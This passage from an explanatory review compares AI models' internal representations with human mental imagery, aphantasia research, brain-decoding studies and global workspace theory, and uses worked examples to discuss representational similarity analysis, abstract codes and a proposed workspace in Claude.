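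This also helps explain why longer reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. GPT-5.1 used on average 13 times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy with pictures hardly changed. In the letter problems, the text contains everything a model needs except knowledge of the alphabet, so more reasoning in words can correct a mistake. More reasoning is much less useful if the model has misjudged the position of a car.

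Models that generated pictures while solving Rush Hour did no better than their text-only counterparts. When Zeller and colleagues replaced the generated pictures with correct ones, the models did much better on a puzzle about fitting shapes into an outline. On several other puzzles, they still did no better than when reasoning in text alone.

### Does "functional aphantasia" describe the problem?

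*Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (Hayashi and Hirata, 2026) describes models as having "functional aphantasia". Hayashi and Hirata tested models on 40 mental rotation problems, each showing an object made of cubes and three alternatives. The task is to find the one alternative that is a different object. People get about 79% right, and guessing would give 33%. GPT-5.2 got 50% right when it answered directly.

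Hayashi and Hirata then gave GPT-5.2 a tool that stored each object in three dimensions, rotated it on request and returned a picture of the result. The model no longer had to imagine the rotation, but its accuracy was still only 50% to 62.5% across ten runs. When the tool could also reset the objects to a standard position, accuracy rose to between 85% and 97.5%. GPT-5.2 could therefore compare the objects once they were lined up, but usually failed to line them up itself.

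Hayashi and Hirata showed GPT-5.2 two pictures of an object, before and after a 15-degree turn, and asked which way it had turned. The model got one of six directions right. When the object turned down, the model answered "up" because the top was visible. When asked to draw an object after a small turn, four image generators returned the original view.

Hayashi and Hirata say that they use "aphantasia" only as a metaphor, but it is misleading because people with aphantasia can usually do mental rotation despite lacking conscious images. GPT-5.2 failed to identify how an object had turned even when it was given actual images. Their other term, "spatial-imagery deficit", fits better, although much of the problem seems to be in perceiving the images rather than imagining the rotation.

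### Asking models how vivid their images are

Psychologists often measure imagery by asking people to imagine scenes and rate how vivid they are. In *Internal World Models as Imagination Networks in Cognitive Agents*, Ranjan and Odegaard (2026) gave two such questionnaires to models from the Gemma and Llama families and compared the answers with those of 2,743 people in Florida, Poland and London.

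The researchers told the models to answer as people with different personalities and imagery abilities. On one questionnaire, where totals run from 32 to 160, the average was 43 when the prompt described aphantasia, 108 for typical imagery and 141 for unusually vivid imagery. The models therefore adjusted their ratings to fit the descriptions. But the researchers changed only the prompt, so the differences are not evidence that a model had more vivid images under some prompts than under others.

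Ranjan and Odegaard also drew each questionnaire as a network of items, linking two items if higher vividness ratings on one tended to go with higher ratings on the other, after controlling for the remaining items. The human networks from different places had similar groups of items and similar central items. The models' networks had little grouping and resembled the human ones only weakly.

Ranjan and Odegaard conclude that people and language models have different internal models of the world. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the links in the human networks come from differences between real people, while those in a model's network come from how one set of weights responds to different prompts. The lack of grouping might therefore reflect how the researchers simulated a population.

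A model can learn how people talk about vivid images without having any, so researchers need to check its vividness ratings against its activations. They could ask an open model to imagine a sunrise and a shop front and rate how vivid each is, then measure how strongly it represents the details of each scene and see whether the more strongly represented one got the higher rating. They could then strengthen the weaker representation and see whether that scene's rating rises.

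## Comparing the internal representations of models and human brains

Psychologists also study mental imagery by measuring brain activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into small cubes of tissue called voxels and tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity in each one. Voxels do not correspond to the numbers in a network's activations, so researchers need an indirect way to compare the two.

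### Comparing distances

*Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed a way to compare a brain with a network without matching voxels to units. Researchers present the same items to both, measure how much the responses to each pair of items differ within each system, and correlate the two sets of differences. Kriegeskorte, Kiani and Bandettini used this method to compare a visual area in monkeys, recorded with electrodes, with the same area in people, recorded with fMRI.

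Suppose a brain region has two voxels. Relative to a baseline, they respond to a cat with (0, 0), a dog with (3, 0), a crab with (0, 4) and a sailboat with (3, 4). The distance between the responses to the cat and the sailboat is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The table gives all six distances, along with those from two imaginary networks.

| Pair | Brain region | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 3 | 6 | 1 |
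| Cat, crab | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Cat, sailboat | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Dog, crab | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Dog, sailboat | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Crab, sailboat | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The brain region's distances correlate at 1 with network A's and at 0.09 with network B's. Network B places the three animals close together and the sailboat far away, while the brain region and network A place the sailboat near the crab. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) explains that the distances summarise which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it plays down.

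Because network A's distances are exactly twice the brain region's, a linear readout can separate the same groups of items in both. Real correlations are much lower, so they don't guarantee this. Even a perfect match would not show that either system contains anything like a picture. Scrambling the pixels of every photograph in an album in the same way would make the photographs unrecognisable but leave the pixel-by-pixel distances between them unchanged. Representational similarity analysis also does not intervene on either system, so it cannot show whether either one uses the distinctions it measures.

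The way researchers process fMRI data can also create similarities. They usually estimate the response to each item from noisy recordings before calculating distances. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) show in *Representational structure or task structure* that this procedure can produce a pattern of similarities that is not in the brain activity.

### Looks or meanings?

Two representations can have similar distances between items for different reasons. A cat is more like a dog than like a table in both appearance and meaning, so a match between the brain and an image network might reflect either. Tian, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating internal representations underlying knowing and experiencing*, tried to separate appearance from meaning using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. One part of CLIP processes images and another processes text.

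The researchers scanned 39 people, some with typical imagery and some with aphantasia. Participants saw two pictures in turn, then a number indicating which one to visualise. They then judged whether a test picture exactly matched the one they had visualised. Both groups were about equally fast and accurate.

Tian and colleagues gave the pictures to CLIP's image encoder and the objects' names to its text encoder. The two resulting sets of distances had a correlation of 0.40, so they measured how well each set matched the brain's distances after controlling for the other.

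Parts of the visual cortex and nearby areas matched the text part in both groups, whether people were looking at the pictures or visualising them. The image part clearly matched brain activity only in people with typical imagery while they were looking at the pictures. The groups differed most in an area towards the back of the left side of the brain.

In that area, people who reported more vivid imagery had brain activity during visualisation that more closely resembled the later layers of CLIP's image encoder. The correlation was 0.39 across all participants, 0.51 among people with typical imagery, and 0.22 among people with aphantasia, which was not statistically significant.

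These results suggest that vivid imagery involves a representation organised by appearance, but they do not isolate what happens during imagery. The two groups' average match with the image part did not differ significantly while they visualised, but it did while they looked at pictures, even though people with aphantasia have no trouble seeing. Tian and colleagues also chose the area because the groups differed there during viewing, so their further tests of that difference there are not independent evidence.

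### Imagery content in people who report no image

Tian and colleagues' participants had just seen the picture they had to visualise, so they could have been remembering it. In *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded activity in the primary visual cortex while 14 people with aphantasia and 18 with typical imagery tried to imagine simple patterns. The primary visual cortex is the first part of the cortex to process most signals from the eyes.

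A decoder could identify what people were trying to imagine equally well whether or not they had aphantasia. But decoding carried over between imagining a pattern and seeing it only in people with typical imagery. Seeing or imagining something on the left normally activates the right side of the visual cortex. In people with aphantasia, attempts at imagery instead activated the same side as the imagined pattern.

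Researchers disagree about whether to call this imagery. The University of New South Wales's *Mind blindness decoded* (2025) quotes Joel Pearson, who co-wrote the study, as saying that people with aphantasia seem to have images that are "too weak or distorted to become conscious". Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025) reply in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery* that activity should not count as unconscious imagery if it lacks the pattern that seeing produces. Chang and colleagues' data fit a difference in format better than a weaker signal, because a weaker signal should also have been harder to decode.

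Scholz and colleagues object that the information, though a decoder can recover it, does not seem to be in the format that seeing produces. Tian and colleagues did find some carry-over from seeing to visualising in people with aphantasia, in an area further along the visual system. But their decoder only had to distinguish animals from large objects such as vehicles, and their comparison with CLIP suggests that meaning could account for much of its success.

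A brain decoder can rely on the same kinds of shortcut as a probe. Someone told to imagine one pattern rather than another may also move their eyes differently or silently repeat a different word. If either behavior affects the visual cortex, a decoder might detect that effect instead of a mental image. Testing the decoder on brain activity recorded while people look at the patterns helps rule out some of these shortcuts, but if the decoder fails, the test doesn't show what it had detected.

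Finding out whether the brain uses the information is also harder. Researchers cannot patch a person's brain activity as they can a network's, so they look for links with performance. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* tested how well people with strong and weak mental imagery, including some with aphantasia, remembered images for a short time. The researchers could reconstruct the remembered images from brain activity equally well in both groups, and the reconstructions closely reflected how precisely people remembered. We would expect this if people used the information, but closer attention could also have improved both the reconstructions and people's memory.

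Researchers who study people can at least compare brain activity with what a person reports. Phillips notes in *Aphantasia reimagined* that questionnaires have long been the standard measure of imagery. But two people with similar experiences may describe them differently. The problem is worse for language models, whose vividness ratings depend on the prompt.

### A readout that works in new situations

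Testing a decoder in a new situation can also show how a representation is organised. Courellis (2025) illustrates this with a pedestrian deciding which way to look before crossing a road. The answer depends on whether people in that country drive on the left or the right, and it is the same in cities and in the countryside.

The table shows two ways that neurons might represent these situations. Each number is the activity of one neuron.

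| Place and driving side | Orderly code | Irregular code |
|---|---|---|
| City, left | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| City, right | (4, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| Countryside, left | (0, 3) | (4, 3, 0) |
| Countryside, right | (4, 3) | (0, 3, 6) |

A linear readout trained only on cities would learn to answer "right" when the first neuron's activity is above 2. This rule also works in the countryside with the orderly code, but it gets both countryside cases wrong with the irregular code. The answer is still linearly decodable from the irregular code, because the first neuron's activity minus the second's plus the third's is above 2 only when people drive on the right. High accuracy from a linear probe trained on every situation therefore doesn't show that a readout trained on only some situations would work in a new one.

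In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024) call a representation abstract if a linear decoder can generalise in this way. They looked for such representations in 17 people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The electrodes recorded more than 3,000 neurons in six brain areas across 42 sessions.

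Patients learned whether to press left or right for each of four images. After every 15 to 32 trials, all four correct answers reversed without warning. A patient who understood this rule needed only one mistake to work out that the other three answers had also changed. So the researchers could tell inference from ordinary learning by checking the patient's first response to an image not yet seen since the reversal.

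In sessions where patients made this inference, activity in the hippocampus represented the current set of answers in an abstract form. The researchers did not find this representation in sessions where patients failed to make the inference, on trials where they made mistakes, or in the other brain areas. It could develop through trial and error, and a verbal explanation of the rule could produce a similar one.

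These results link an orderly representation to successful reasoning, but they are correlations. A patient who paid more attention might have had both clearer neural activity and better answers. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus*, a study of rodents, makes the stronger claim that this kind of inference depends on abstract representations. It also trained decoders on one type of trial and tested them on another.

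Researchers can make the same measurement on artificial networks. *A neural mechanism for online discovery of latent contexts* trained a decoder to identify the current context from a network's hidden units when the inputs were below average for that context, then tested it when they were above average, and vice versa. Qin and colleagues found language models that combine names and family roles by addition. This is also an orderly code, so a readout trained to detect a role with some names should work with others. They could also change the models' answers by editing the roles, which is evidence that the models use this information. The recordings from patients lack such evidence.

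The hippocampus may also represent intermediate steps, as Claude represents "spider" when asked about an animal that spins webs. *Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice* used representational similarity analysis to compare hippocampal activity during a sound with activity during related visual cues. The study found that when inferences were correct, activity during the sound anticipated what was linked to it, which the study calls a prospective code.

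### Leaving out what a plan does not need

Irrelevant details can stay in an orderly code without interfering. But when people plan, they may not represent some details at all. Ho and colleagues (2021) call this value-guided construal in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. In their theory, a person weighs how much a detail would improve the plan against the effort of keeping it in mind.

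An imaginary maze with three obstacles illustrates this. Obstacle A blocks the direct route, B slightly lengthens the obvious way around A, and C is in a distant corner. Suppose that keeping an obstacle in mind takes as much effort as walking two steps.

| Obstacles kept in mind | Steps to the goal | Mental cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| A | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| A and B | 11 | 4 | 15 |
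| A, B and C | 11 | 6 | 17 |

The best choice is to represent only A, because the effort of including B outweighs the step it would save. Ho and colleagues tested the theory by asking people to plan routes through mazes. Predictions the researchers had registered in advance helped explain which obstacles people were aware of and which they could remember.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) illustrates the same trade-off with a driver overtaking a car. Thinking only about that car is easier, but the driver might then hit another car in the passing lane. The study uses people's behaviour to estimate which details they left out of their thinking.

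This kind of simplification leaves out information, unlike Simon's magic square, which preserves all the information in number scrabble. A person who has represented only obstacle A has an easier problem, but may need to look at the maze again if the goal moves to C's corner.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues' larger maze network seems to have done the opposite, since probes could recover nearly every wall before it began its route. But a probe's accuracy is a different measure from a person's awareness or memory, and a person's brain might register an obstacle that the person cannot recall. Researchers could make a closer comparison by checking whether walls near the network's route are easier to decode than other walls, or whether the network relies more on those near its route.

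### Does Claude have a workspace like the human one?

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work without awareness, such as those for recognising faces and parsing sentences. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to many of these systems at once. A person can then report it, remember it and use it in a new task.

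Gurnee and colleagues used this theory to interpret the J-space, their name for the representations they found in Claude with the Jacobian lens. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, conclude in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026) that the J-space approximates the functional architecture of conscious processing but differs from the human workspace in important ways.

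The similarities Dehaene and Naccache see are mostly in what the representations do. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in any layer's activations, yet many parts of the model read from it and write to it. Claude uses it for flexible reasoning but can do many routine tasks without it. For example, Claude routinely tracks the length of a line, but the count enters the J-space only when a task explicitly calls for it. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to information that people process automatically and can become aware of when necessary.

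Reportability is another listed similarity, but it follows from the method, since the Jacobian lens detects only directions for words. The same representations also affect Claude's reasoning when it does not mention them, which is more informative.

| Feature | Human workspace | Claude's J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Working memory usually holds 3 or 4 items | About 25 active concepts, many of them overlapping |
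| Entry | Sudden and all-or-none | Some evidence of a sharp change between layers |
| Physical basis | Probably specialised neurons with long connections | Directions across ordinary units that also carry other information |
| Continuing activity | Loops between brain areas | No loops within a single pass through the model |
| Lasting memory of events | Yes | Conversations do not change the model's weights |

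The difference in capacity may be smaller than it looks, because several of the 25 concepts can be words for aspects of the same thing. In a later analysis, Gurnee and colleagues found only one or two coherent ideas in each layer and about six in total. Holding a concept in mind interferes with Claude's arithmetic, but Dehaene and Naccache say it is still unclear whether Claude's limits resemble people's.

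The models' lack of loops is a larger difference, since loops let the brain sustain activity without new input. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a model's successive layers and the text it writes may partly substitute for loops. But a model that is not processing or generating text has nothing like the spontaneous activity of a resting brain. Models also lack a body and, they argue, probably any sense of a continuous self.

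Dehaene and Naccache proposed several tests based on experiments with people. In one, a person learns that one event predicts another after a delay, which their theory says requires conscious access. Jack Lindsey, one of the Anthropic researchers, suggested a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence predicts the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. For instance, a sequence that begins with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent.

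Dehaene and Naccache's commentary was not a fully independent assessment. They discussed the findings with Lindsey while Anthropic was still writing its report, and Dehaene used Claude to help draft the commentary. However, these discussions also led to new experiments that could have counted against the comparison.

Dehaene and Naccache also propose a test that would use almost the same method for people and models. People sometimes see a barely visible image and sometimes miss it. If they see it, about a quarter of a second later activity suddenly spreads across the brain and persists. If they miss it, the activity soon dies away. Dehaene and Naccache call this sudden spread ignition. They suggest showing the same picture at different levels of contrast to a model that accepts images. If the model has a similar threshold, its early layers should respond more strongly as the contrast rises,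 while the J-space should switch on abruptly. Gurnee and colleagues have found something similar with ambiguous evidence. Early layers represent the evidence as ambiguous, and later layers settle on one possibility. But a model may also have to settle on one interpretation to choose its next word, so a sharp change in its later layers would not by itself show that it has a workspace like the human one.
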